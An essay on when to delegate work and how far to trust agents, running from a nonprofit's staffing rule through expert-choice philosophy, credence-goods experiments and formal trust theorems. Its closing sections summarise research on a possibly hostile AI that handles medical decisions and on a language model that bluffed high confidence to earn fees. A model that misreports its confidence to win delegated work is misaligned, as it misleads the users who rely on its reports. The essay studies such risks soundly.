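The landlady's trial of a handyman works only if she can tell a good shower seal from a bad one. The most cautious view of delegation is that she should learn to seal a shower before she pays anyone else to do it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, tells its staff not to delegate work they don't know how to do unless they really have to or the task is highly specialised. Lightcone published the rule in November 2025, and its head, who posts as habryka, defended it against a long series of objections.

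### What the rule is for

Lightcone adopted the rule to prevent three kinds of failure that can happen when the principal doesn't know what good work looks like. She will probably pick someone incompetent. Even if she picks someone good, he may notice that she has no standard and stop trying. Or she may set an impossible standard to make sure he works hard, in which case he either quits or lies about how the work is going.

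Sometimes a delegated task turns out to hold up the whole project, and a principal who can't do it herself can't speed it up. The agent may also realize that being indispensable gives him power over her, and protect that power by keeping anyone else from learning the job.

The last kind of failure comes from agents hiring helpers or building systems to do the work for them. Someone good at a task may be bad at both hiring and building systems, and the helpers can become a department that exists mainly to keep itself going. Lightcone's head says he has seen ten-person organisations where three people worked in such a department.

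A principal who demands the impossible in effect trusts too little, because she gets less from a good agent than he could give. An indispensable agent is a different problem, because he may have been as able and honest as she expected when she hired him. In that case, her estimate of p was right, but L grew afterwards, when replacing him became expensive.

The rule requires only basic competence. A principal can hire someone ten times faster or better than she is, as long as she knows enough to set a realistic standard, step in if the work stalls, and inspect any system the agent has built. If a toilet leaks, for example, an employee who has never fixed one should call a plumber, ask what he would do first, and then do it herself while he watches. She pays him for his time, and next time she can hire a plumber to do the job, because she knows roughly how long it takes and what a sound repair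 looks like. A lawsuit is too serious to handle this way, so staff should hire a lawyer, but also draft a defence with a language model and go through it with the lawyer until they understand the main constraints.

The principal has to learn the skill only once, so the rule makes most sense for work that comes up repeatedly. Suppose the landlady spends £150 worth of time learning to seal a shower, and can then recognise a 95 per cent handyman by asking how he would do the job. Hiring him gains her £55 a job on average, so she recovers the £150 after three jobs. A homeowner who has one shower resealed every ten years would need decades to recover it.

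### Objections from Lightcone's readers

Several readers doubted that the rule could work in a large organisation, because it seems to require the chief executive to master everything the company does. Lightcone's head conceded that it might well not scale, and said he hadn't chosen it with hundreds of staff in mind. But he thinks people greatly overestimate how long it takes to learn the basics of a job, which in his experience is usually a few days. He spends about a fifth of his time learning to do things he has never done.

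One reader proposed a version for bigger firms, in which a manager normally needs to be able to do only the work one level below her own. Another pointed out that choosing lawyers is itself a task, so a chief executive could learn to do it well and then employ a recruiter to do it. These versions are more practical but give less protection, because the person at the top still depends on people whose work she couldn't judge. She has to trust the judgement of the managers in between, much as she would have to trust a chain of checkers.

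Someone also asked who would do the event invoices while the staff member was fixing the toilet. The principle of comparative advantage implies that even a person who is better at plumbing than the plumber should hire him if her time is worth more elsewhere. Lightcone's head replied with the example of a bad plumber who floods a bathroom, wastes ten hours and ruins half a wooden floor because nobody could tell he was bad. Lightcone's head estimated that learning the common repairs takes about two hours.

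That answer is fair for toilets, but whether it holds for other work depends on how badly the work can go wrong without anyone noticing. Another reader remarked that nobody would benefit from studying the whole fertiliser supply chain before eating breakfast. People can safely leave farming to others because they can taste most of what matters to them, and inspectors test for much of what they can't taste.

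Electrical work troubled some readers more, because an amateur who wires a kitchen badly may not discover the mistake until the house catches fire. Defenders of the rule answered that modern building codes make a fire from a single mistake unlikely, and that a careful amateur can check for hot spots with a thermal camera or pay a professional to inspect the work. Lightcone's head wants people to understand the steps well enough to judge how difficult a job is, but he doesn't encourage them to run their own electrical lines. His position is sensible, but it changes the rule from being able to do the work to understanding how someone else does it. An amateur who pays for an inspection is also trusting an expert's judgment, which she was trying to avoid.

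The strongest objection to the rule is that doing a task and judging it are different skills. Testing the seal on the landlady's shower, for instance, was much easier than making it. And a person who can seal a shower adequately may still not understand why an expert does it differently. One supporter of the rule estimated how much skill you need to hire well. To reliably hire someone in the top tenth of a trade, you or somebody you trust should be in the top quarter. To hire someone in the top hundredth, you need to be in the top tenth, and to avoid complete charlatans you need only be better than the bottom quarter. The numbers are guesses, but the pattern seems plausible. It implies that basic competence protects a principal from fraud better than it helps her find the best agent. And because the skill can belong to "somebody you trust", the estimate also allows you to delegate work you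 couldn't do yourself.

Readers also argued about whether people who are good at a job make good managers of it. One said that great salespeople often make bad sales managers, while the head of Lightcone offered to bet heavily that skill at a job and skill at managing it are correlated. Both may be right. Most good engineering managers are probably good engineers, even if most good engineers would dislike spending all day dealing with people. The rule requires only that good managers usually be good at the work they manage.

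### Grove's milder advice

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, took a softer view in a 1983 management book, excerpted in *Favorite quotes from “High Output Management”*. He thought that managers remain responsible for the tasks they delegate and must keep monitoring them, because "delegation without follow-through is abdication". Monitoring is easier when the manager knows the work, so a manager who has a choice should delegate what she knows best. Grove warned that managers would feel reluctant to do this. A manager who was once a good engineer would presumably rather keep the engineering and delegate the budget she doesn't understand.

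He allows for the manager who has no choice, while Lightcone's rule does so only as an exception. He also worries about too much checking. Going into every detail of a delegated task would be like testing every item a factory makes, so he recommends looking closely at a few details chosen at random.

Random checks catch common faults much better than rare ones. If a handyman has botched ten of twenty jobs and the landlady inspects four at random, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one bad job. If he has botched only two, her chance falls to about 37 per cent.

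Grove's own hiring shows that a manager can test a candidate in a field he doesn't know. He once interviewed a man from the food service industry for a job as a cost accountant. The candidate knew nothing about semiconductors, and Grove knew nothing about finance, so Grove explained the manufacturing process step by step and asked what a finished wafer would cost. The man asked some questions, worked out the basic principles of the accounting, and reached the correct answer.

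Grove could judge this because he tested the candidate on a subject he knew himself. He learned that the candidate could solve problems, and the man turned out well. But Grove couldn't have learned from the test whether the candidate knew any tax law, so he had to rely on other evidence for that, such as the man's Harvard degree.

### When to borrow someone else's judgement

In 2022, people in the effective altruism movement argued over the related question of when to adopt another person's view in place of your own, which they called deferring. The case for deferring is that somebody has better judgement than you on most questions, so if you want the right answer more than you want to work it out yourself, you should find that person and believe them.

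Delegation can go wrong even when the other person has better judgement. A homeowner may have too much to explain to an architect in one telephone call, such as how her family uses the kitchen and which neighbour will complain. The architect's advice, based on the little she managed to tell him, could then be worse than her own decision. She also learns less by following advice than by acting on her own ideas and seeing what happens.

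Critics of deferring added that a borrowed opinion comes without the reasons behind it. A homeowner who knows only that an expert told her not to remove a wall can't tell whether a new steel beam would change the advice. When many people borrow opinions from each other, they also count the same evidence several times, and hype and fraud become easier. But even one of the sharpest critics thought it was no use telling people to defer less, because the world is so complicated that most of what anyone does involves deferring. Others suggested treating a borrowed view as temporary and saying that it is borrowed.

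Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a much stronger position, associated with Michael Huemer and other philosophers, that a layperson should set her own judgement aside completely where there are identifiable experts. On this view, she assesses evidence less reliably than they do and tends to be overconfident, so giving her own opinion any weight will probably make her less accurate. Jennifer Lackey objects that the layperson would then have to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. The donor who found some assumptions about deworming "absolutely ludicrous" was in a similar position. Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection has more force against deferring to a single expert than to a broad consensus, since scientific truths can sound absurd too.

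This debate raises a difficulty for Lightcone's rule. Worsnip suggests that below some level of competence, a person's own judgement only makes matters worse. If so, a few days of study might leave someone confident enough to overrule a specialist but not competent enough to do it well. Yet people who always defer may never become competent enough to stop. Someone who asks their plumber questions but keeps hiring the plumber probably avoids both dangers.

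### Five kinds of evidence for an outsider

Plato raised the underlying problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers an outsider who has to choose between two disagreeing specialists and can't become a specialist in time. Suppose one surveyor tells our homeowner that the wall between her kitchen and dining room holds up the floor above, and another says she can safely knock it down. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use to choose between them.

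She can listen to their arguments, though she won't be able to check most of what they say about loads and joists, or whether it supports their conclusions. But she may notice that the first surveyor answers every point the second makes, while the second never answers the first. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. It can mislead, because a practised talker can sound better informed than he is, which is why lawyers coach expert witnesses.

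She can also ask other surveyors. The value of their agreement depends on how they reached it, which Goldman shows with a piece of probability theory. When a surveyor says that the wall is load-bearing, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(he says so if it is true) / P(he says so if it is false)

Suppose this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the homeowner first thought the chances were even, the odds are now 4 to 1, and she should be 80 per cent sure. If a second, equally good surveyor examines the wall separately and agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if the second surveyor signs whatever the first one writes, he would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so his ratio is 1 and she should still be 80 per cent sure.

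Even if the second surveyor agrees with only 60 per cent of the first one's reports, his agreement adds nothing if he is no more likely to agree with the true ones than the false ones. The sociology professors at Columbia who repeated each other's opinions of students gave evidence of this kind. In Worsnip's account, Lackey replies that real experts rarely just repeat each other, since they do at least some checking of each other's work. That seems right, so a large consensus usually counts for something, but the homeowner still doesn't know how much weight to give four surveyors against three.

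She might next look at credentials. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because an examining body certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts the body itself accepts. If the examiners are wrong, so are the people they certify. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals in the United States had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

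The surveyors' interests are often the easiest thing for her to discover. If the second one also owns the firm that would remove the wall, she has a reason to discount his opinion. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could have arisen because companies chose to study their most promising drugs. Evidence about interests doesn't help her choose between experts when both stand to gain, or when their whole profession shares a bias. It is also of limited use in delegation, since nearly every tradesman who recommends work hopes to be hired for it.

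Goldman thinks the last kind of evidence, the experts' past success, may be the best. Worsnip reports that Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen both object that judging this success seems to require the knowledge the outsider lacks. To know whether a surveyor was right about earlier walls, you apparently have to know about walls. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions that others can't make must know something they don't.

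The homeowner can learn little from a surveyor's track record, because most clients heed his warnings. They pay for a steel beam, the ceiling stays up, and nobody finds out whether the wall was supporting anything. The homeowner would learn a lot more if clients had ignored the warnings and their ceilings had fallen in.

### Services whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can see the result but can't tell whether she got the service she needed. A driver whose car runs again after a £600 repair doesn't know whether a £60 repair would have fixed it.

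Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran an experiment with 936 students to find out what protects people who buy such services. Each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and didn't know which. A seller posted a price for each. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the buyer needed, provided one of the treatments and charged one of the prices. An adequate treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer and an inadequate one nothing. The expensive treatment always worked but cost the seller 6 points to provide, while the cheap one cost 2. If the buyer walked away, both got 1.6 points. They played sixteen rounds.

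In some versions, the sellers had to provide a good enough treatment, a safeguard the researchers call liability. In others, they had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, so the buyer always knew what he had received.

| Safeguard | Trades made | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyer's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Seller must charge for the treatment given | 50% | 16% | 1.06 |
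| Seller must give adequate treatment | 82% | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 2.37 |

Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 points they could have earned by refusing every offer. More than half of those who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one. But even with no safeguard, more than a quarter of the sellers gave every buyer what he needed in all sixteen rounds.

Letting buyers see which treatment they had received made almost no difference, although standard economic theory predicted it would solve the problem. In theory, a seller who wants customers will set prices that give her the same profit on both treatments, such as 6 and 10 points, so she has no reason to give the wrong one. Hardly any sellers did this. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Buyers knew the costs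 and could have worked this out, but many traded anyway.

Reputation and competition helped less than one might hope. Without either safeguard, buyers traded more often when they could recognise sellers they had met before, but sellers still gave the cheap treatment to 56 per cent of the buyers who needed the expensive one. This may be partly because half the buyers in any round needed only the cheap treatment, so even a cheating seller satisfied them. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without a safeguard the players achieved only 13 per cent of the possible gains.

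The experiment counts against the cautious view in one respect. Buyers who knew nothing about the treatments did well when sellers had to provide an adequate one, so a legal duty can substitute for the buyer's own knowledge. But in the laboratory a computer enforced that duty perfectly. Elsewhere someone has to establish what the buyer needed, and usually only another expert can do that. The results also suggest that openness about what an agent did is of little use to a principal who doesn't know what the agent should have done. For example, an itemised repair bill helps a driver only if she knows which repairs her car needed.

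Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that knowledge itself protects people. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may hesitate to recommend a doubtful operation to someone who can question it. But doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

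### How much a track record proves

A principal who can see whether each job succeeded can work out how much she can infer from a record. Suppose a handyman has sealed eighteen showers in a row without a leak, and the landlady needs a success rate above 0.84. If his true rate were exactly 0.84, the probability of such a run would be 0.84¹⁸, or about 4 per cent, and if his rate were lower, the run would be less likely still. The run therefore supports a rate above 0.84 at 95 per cent confidence. Seventeen successes would just miss that standard. If he had failed once, she would need to see twenty-eight jobs in all.

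This doesn't mean that he has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how common good handymen are. In the landlady's ten-job trial, nine successes were enough because she already knew how common good handymen were and how much worse the others were. If she had insisted on eighteen straight successes, she would have turned away about three in five of the good handymen, since even a man who does 95 per cent of jobs well will usually fail at least once in eighteen.

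Track records are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a gas fitter saves the landlady £100 but a mistake would cost her £99,900, she breaks even at a success rate of 0.999, ignoring the overhead. To conclude with the same confidence that his failure rate is below one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 jobs without an accident (roughly three divided by the failure rate), which would take a fitter doing five jobs a week about twelve years. For dangers like this she needs more than his own record, such as the pooled records of all licensed fitters or an inspector who understands how gas leaks happen. This gives the cautious view some support, because someone who knows how an accident happens can look for its causes before it occurs.

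Both calculations assume that the jobs were similar and that one result didn't affect the next. She may learn little about how he would handle an old bathroom with a crooked floor from eighteen showers in one new block, with the same tray and dry walls. The calculations also assume that she has seen all of his jobs and didn't pick him because of his luck. In a town with a hundred handymen who each do 80 per cent of jobs well, about two will have a perfect run of eighteen by chance. A landlady who looks for the best record in town will find one of those two, and his work for her will still have a one in five chance of leaking.

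When buyers can't tell even afterwards whether they got what they needed, as with a credence good, an agent may behave badly and still have a record with no failures. If a mechanic replaces parts that were sound, his customers still drive away in working cars. Even 3,000 sincere good reviews from them wouldn't show that he had ever done the right repair.

### What a donor can check

Someone who gives to a charitable fund is in a worse position than the driver, because the benefits go to other people. Dulleck and colleagues note that some economists also use the term "credence good" for things like organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but never see whether they got it. Donations are similar, because a donor in Leeds won't notice if the medicine a fund pays for doesn't arrive in a village in Malawi.

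Under Lightcone's rule, she would learn to do the fund's work before handing it over. She could spend a week assessing one charity, which should at least teach her what questions a good assessment has to answer. If the fund publishes its reasons for each grant, she could then make good use of Grove's spot checks by picking four grants at random and seeing whether the reasons hold up. This could reveal a habit of careless reasoning but would probably miss a single terrible grant.

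The fund can make itself easier to judge by turning claims that only specialists can assess into predictions that anyone can check later. Suppose it predicts that a grant will put clinics in thirty villages by the end of next year. A donor who knows nothing about public health can check this if she can get an honest count of the clinics. But she still can't tell whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, which is most of what she is paying the fund to decide at the highest of Gooen's levels, where the fund chooses its own aims.

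A donor can't easily rely on other people's opinions to judge a funder. Gooen's impression is that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplies most of the money for work in effective altruism, and he observes that many people feel uncomfortable discussing their relationship with it openly because of its power. Those best able to judge its decisions often depend on its grants, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. The funder also has trouble judging and controlling the people it supports. Someone speaking from the funder's side replied to Gooen that it could withdraw money after the fact but couldn't have stopped the founder of FTX from going on podcasts.

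Donors take some things about the fund's own organisation on trust. Gooen later heard that in mid-2025 Coefficient Giving had closed the team that worked on priorities among global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and dangerous AI. He knew of no public announcement but said he might have missed one. In a frank reply to his post, the team's former lead explained that the staff who ran the separate grant programmes had more expertise and better contacts than the prioritisation team. The team had ended up supporting a mixture of those staff's projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants, and the leadership decided that this arrangement wouldn't answer its most important questions.

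The explanation is fairly credible because the person giving it was admitting that their own team hadn't succeeded. It also describes the outsider's problem inside a funder, where generalists had to find something useful to tell specialists who knew more than they did. But donors and grantees could read it only because Gooen had heard about the closure privately and mentioned it publicly.

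## Trusting an agent with every decision or only with some

A donor who cannot check each of a fund's grants might still ask how good the fund's judgement must be before she lets it decide everything. For a single job, the threshold is the break-even probability. A principal needs total trust to hand over every decision she could ever face, and that is much harder to justify.

### Total trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that deferring completely to somebody means preferring his decisions to your own on any matter. They compare this to giving him power of attorney. He would use his own beliefs to pursue your aims, so the choice between his decisions and yours depends only on whose beliefs are the better guide.

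A principal totally trusts an agent if, whenever she learns that his estimate of a quantity is at least t, her own estimate is at least t as well. In symbols,

E(X | agent's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

where E is the principal's estimate. This has to hold for every quantity X and every number t. X might be the cost of a repair or next week's rainfall. It can also stand for a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, in which case the estimate is a probability. The condition works downwards too, so if she learns that he expects a repair to cost at most £500, she must also expect it to cost at most £500.

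Dorst and his colleagues proved that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision exactly when she totally trusts the agent. Suppose a homeowner doesn't totally trust her builder. If she learned that he expected a new kitchen to add at least £20,000 to the value of her house, she would expect it to add only £18,000. If he had to choose for her between the kitchen's added value and a fixed sum just under £20,000, he would choose the kitchen whenever he expected it to add £20,000 or more. She expects only £18,000 in those cases, so she would do better to take the fixed sum herself and shouldn't leave this decision to him.

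For the other half of the proof, suppose she does totally trust him and he has to choose between A and B. He picks A when his estimate of the difference in value, A minus B, is zero or more. By the definition of total trust, her estimate of the difference is then also zero or more. The same reasoning applies when he picks B. On average, therefore, she does at least as well by letting him choose as by settling on either option herself. The result also holds for three or more options, though the proof is harder.

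A principal can trust an agent's answer to every yes-or-no question without trusting the agent totally. In one of the paper's examples, put into pounds here, a bet wins £29, loses £3 or loses £13, depending on which of three outcomes occurs. The client gives these outcomes chances of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, so she expects to lose 26p. She isn't sure what her adviser believes, but on each of the three possibilities he would expect to gain at least 30p and would take the bet. She would rather refuse it, even though she would follow him on any single question about which outcome will occur. Valuing the bet requires him to weigh all three chances and amounts together, and she doesn't trust him to do that.

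Total trust is a weaker requirement than an older principle called Reflection, under which someone who learns an expert's opinion should adopt it exactly. Reflection can lead to a contradiction when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the best surveyor in town is only 80 per cent sure that he is the best. A homeowner who learns that he is the best must be certain of it, so she can't also adopt his 80 per cent confidence. Total trust avoids the contradiction because it only requires her to be at least 80 per cent sure.

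Dorst and colleagues show that a principal totally trusts an agent exactly when she expects his estimates to be more accurate than hers by every reasonable scoring method. A method is reasonable, in their sense, if people expect to score best by giving their honest estimate. Even if she expects him to do better on one of these methods, such as squared error, which is commonly used to rank forecasters, she may still have good reason to make some decisions herself.

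### Letting a forecaster choose the bets

Hardly anyone deserves total trust about everything. Dorst and colleagues observe that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore define a local version of total trust that covers only the quantities on which the agent is an expert.

*Local Trust*, an informal post based on their paper, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice, who is always 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent confident of rain. Her record over 300 days might look like this:

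| Alice's confidence in rain | Days | Days on which it rains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so before you hear her forecast you should put the chance of rain at 40 per cent. If you hear that she is 75 per cent confident, you should put it at 70 per cent, because she is slightly overconfident on those days. But if you learn only that she is *at least* 75 per cent confident, you should put it at 75 per cent. She is at least that confident on 120 days, including the 20 on which she is certain, and it rains on 90 of those 120. Your estimate is then just high enough for you to totally trust her about rain.

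Suppose somebody will offer you a bet on rain, and you have to decide in advance whether to let Alice accept or refuse it for you. The table gives your average result for three possible bets. For comparison, the last column gives your average result if you could hear her forecast first and then decide for yourself.

| The bet | You decide without her | Alice decides | You hear her forecast, then decide |
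|---|---|---|---|
| Win £80 or lose £20 | £20 | £24 | £24 |
| Win £50 or lose £50 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Win £28 or lose £72 | £0 | £1.20 | £1.87 |

The third bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. Alice takes it on her 75 per cent days, when the real chance is 70 per cent, and this mistake costs you 67p on average. You are still better off than if you had decided without her, because you would have refused the bet every day and missed the days when she is certain. The same is true at other stakes. On the days when she accepts a bet, it rains at least as often as the bet requires.

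Alice can be an expert on rain even though you know more than she does about how reliable her forecasts are. Your knowledge of her overconfidence is useful, which is why the last column is sometimes higher than the one before it. If you have time to hear an honest expert's opinion before deciding, it is better to hear it and then decide yourself. But this can be a mistake when the expert's aims differ from yours. The café owner, for example, did better by letting her manager place the order than by asking for his advice.

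### When the agent wants something else

Total trust justifies handing over every decision only if the agent wants what the principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption and find that the principal then needs near-perfect alignment to hand over every decision, meaning the agent's aims must match hers almost completely. She may not know beforehand exactly what he believes or wants, but whatever that turns out to be, if she found out and then preferred one option to another, he must prefer it too.

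This condition is so strict because "every decision" includes those where the agent's interests conflict with those of the person delegating. A landlady and the agent who manages her flats may agree about repairs, rents and tenants, but if she let him make every decision, he would also decide how much to pay himself.

She can accept a much bigger difference in aims if she hands over only some decisions. Say the letting agent makes 100 decisions a year. In 95 of them he knows more than she does and wants the same thing, and each decision gains her £20. In the other five, such as whether to hire his brother's plumbing firm, his interests conflict with hers, and each decision costs her £500. If she delegates everything, she loses £600 a year. If she keeps those five decisions for herself and does no worse than before, she gains £1,900. This only works if she can recognise the five in advance,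 which she may not be able to do if he decides which plumbers to tell her about.

Even when a principal can't separate the decisions, the agent's knowledge may make up for the difference in their aims. In Herrmann and colleagues' first example of this, the principal can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it shut and get nothing. The agent looks inside another box and learns one value that hers doesn't hold. But he has his own reasons for opening or not opening boxes, so he acts as if every box held either 4 points more than it does or 3 points less, and she doesn't know which.

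In the second example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the agent can again rule out one value. This time he cares about the square root of each amount, so a loss of $400 bothers him only four times as much as a loss of $25. Working through every case gives these averages for the principal:

| Who decides | First box (points) | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, without the agent's information | 2.00 | $0 |
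| An informed agent with her aims | 2.33 | $29.17 |
| The informed agent with different aims | 1.92 | $22.92 |

She shouldn't delegate the first box, because the agent's odd preferences cost her slightly more than his information is worth. She should delegate the second. He sometimes opens it when she would have left it shut, but without him she would never open it at all. (Herrmann and colleagues have her pay him $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. Counting only the money, she should pay him no more than about $23.)

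So far the agent has faced the same decisions the principal would have faced. But an agent often faces different ones, because different people contact him and he can take different actions. A letting agent, for example, may hear from companies seeking flats for their staff that would never have contacted the landlady. He may also be able to sign a five-year lease that she can't get out of. To decide whether to use him, she has to compare how well she would do on the decisions that would come to her with how well he would do on the ones that would come to him.

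An agent's reach can outweigh everything else about it. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegating to someone who is trying to harm you could be rational, if the worst option open to that person is better for you than the best option open to you. Reach can also count against an agent who shares your aims. Herrmann and colleagues expect AI systems to encounter situations that people wouldn't, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

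Reach is probably the hardest of the three factors to find evidence about. The landlady may have watched the letting agent fill ordinary flats for years without learning how he would handle a company that wants the whole building. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could alternate between delegating and deciding for herself, and gradually learn which works better. This method led to the right choice in their early simulations, but they warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

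### An agent that may be hostile

The letting agent would like a higher fee, but he doesn't want the flats damaged. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI system that may want exactly the opposite of what its principal wants. Suppose a hospital lets such a system choose which patients to treat. A treated patient counts as 1 if they benefit and −1 if they don't, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The hospital doesn't know whether the system is friendly or hostile, but it can fix the number of treatments and limit how much the data reveal about who would benefit.

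In one example, treatment would help 80 out of 180 patients. If the hospital gives the system unlimited information and orders 80 treatments, a friendly system treats exactly the right people and scores 80, while a hostile one treats 80 of the other 100 and scores −80. A cautious hospital that gives five-eighths of the weight to the worst case and three-eighths to the best would value this arrangement at −20, so it would do better to treat nobody. When the information is unlimited, every point added to the best case takes a point from the worst case, so no hospital that gives more than half the weight to the worst case should use the system on those terms.

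The hospital can improve its position by blurring the data so that the system can still identify patients who will certainly benefit, but not patients who certainly won't. In any set of patients the system can pick out, at least a third would benefit. The hospital also cuts the number of treatments to 30. A friendly system can still find 30 patients who will benefit, and scores 30. At worst, a hostile one treats 10 who benefit and 20 who don't, and scores −10. With the same weights as before, the hospital now values the arrangement at +5, and Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital can't do better.

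Where treatment helps most people, the hospital should blur the data the other way. It would treat everyone by default, so a friendly system helps by finding the few who wouldn't benefit, while a hostile one would try to find people who certainly would benefit and exclude them from treatment.

Fudenberg and Liang also work out which patients a hospital should leave to the system. In their example, treatment helps 44 per cent of people under 40, 70 per cent of those in middle age and 10 per cent of those over 75. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should first take back decisions about the oldest patients, then the middle-aged, and finally the youngest. It needs the system least for the oldest patients, because treating none of them would be right 90 per cent of the time.

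Andrew Grove advised managers to delegate the work they know best, and he expected them to inspect it afterwards. The hospital in this model can count treatments but can't check whether each choice was right, so it should instead use the system where its own knowledge is least helpful.

The scheme will be hard to apply, because the hospital has to know how much its data could reveal to a system that finds patterns no doctor can see. Removing the obvious columns from a spreadsheet may not be enough. The limit on the number of treatments is much easier to enforce.

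### An agent who is paid when you choose him

Alice deserved trust about rain because she bet according to her real opinion. Suppose she instead earned a fee for every bet she placed, and treated half of her 25 per cent days as 75 per cent days. She would then seem at least 75 per cent confident on 180 days out of 300, but it would rain on only 105 of them, or 58 per cent. If you let her decide when to take the bet that wins £28 or loses £72, you would lose an average of £8.20 a day, even though she would know as much about the weather as before.

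*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent with this kind of incentive. For each task, a user can do the work herself or pay an agent a fee that is less of a burden to her than doing the work. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed, and reports either high or low confidence. It keeps the fee even if it fails. Some agents are always honest, and the rest report whatever will earn them the most in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

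Arghal and colleagues prove that these self-interested agents won't all report honestly. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident one, so an agent could claim to be confident about a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Agents whose reputation would survive a failure therefore bluff on every hard task. Those with a more fragile reputation bluff less often, unless they care mainly about the immediate fee. In Pettit's account, a good opinion gives people something to live up to, but here it can also let agents cheat.

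Paying an agent only for success would reduce the temptation to bluff about hard tasks but wouldn't remove it, since an agent that bluffs will sometimes succeed and get paid.

The researchers then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. In another version, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. When the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game, about 87 per cent of the answers for which it claimed at least 90 per cent confidence were correct. Inside the game, that figure fell to 74 per cent.

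Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted reports like those in the first version would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A more sceptical user could recover less than a third of that loss, because she would know that the agent exaggerates but not which of its confident reports to believe. The model was playing a game in which only fees counted, so the experiment is better evidence of how such incentives can affect language models than of how often the models bluff in ordinary use.

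### Handing over the choice of aim

Total trust is a relation between two people's beliefs, and the principal's beliefs may be foolish. A client who believes everything a swindler tells her may totally trust him, and she should then, by her own estimate, give him power of attorney. The theorem establishes what follows from her trust, but she still needs evidence to justify that trust.

The theorem also doesn't include the cost of delegating. Some decisions are so easy that the principal and the agent would make the same choice, and if the agent charges anything for those, the principal should make them herself. It also leaves out people who like to decide things for themselves, or who have to justify their decisions to an auditor.

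Both theorems assume that the principal can put a probability on everything the agent might believe. They also assume that principal and agent are consistent, calculating decision-makers, which few people are. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may have inconsistent preferences too. They argue that if handing over every decision is hard to justify when the agent's reasoning is consistent and well understood, it will be harder still when the agent's aims are obscure. That seems right for delegating everything, but it does little to help a principal decide whether to trust an erratic agent with one particular job.

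At Gooen's highest level of delegation, the agent chooses the aim as well as the means. A fund at this level may do whatever it finds useful with the money donors give it, but it has no say in where they live or whom they marry. A donor can therefore use it without the near-perfect alignment that Herrmann and colleagues require for universal delegation, in which the agent makes every decision. She needs good reason to think that the fund will do better than she would, on average, across the decisions it is likely to face. One such reason is that it will hear about projects she would never find.

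She can also keep the decisions in which the managers' interests obviously conflict with hers, such as how much they earn, who audits them and whether they get more money next year. She doesn't need to know anything about public health to see that the managers shouldn't make those decisions for her.

A disagreement about values is harder to deal with this way. Suppose she cares mostly about people alive today, while the fund's managers give equal weight to people who will live centuries from now. They might disagree about almost every large grant. If she kept those decisions for herself, she would have little left to delegate, and if she handed them over, the managers' superior knowledge would mostly help them pursue aims she doesn't share. She would probably do better with a fund that chooses among charities for a purpose she has set.

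## Do people trust too little or too much?

A landlady can lose money by trusting a handyman too little or too much, but the break-even formula doesn't show which mistake people usually make. Finding out is hard because researchers need to know both how far people trust an agent and how far he deserves it. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues point out in *Trust as a personal resource* that employees will readily say whether they trust their supervisor, but whether the supervisor is trustworthy is hard to establish. Economists have looked for an answer in people's incomes, and psychologists have used games where they can count how many strangers behave honestly.

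### Trust and income

*The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) describes an investor who decides how much money to put into a venture that someone else runs. An honest partner returns the investor's share of the proceeds, while a cheat keeps everything. The investor puts in more if she thinks more partners are honest, and on average she does best when her belief matches the true share of honest partners.

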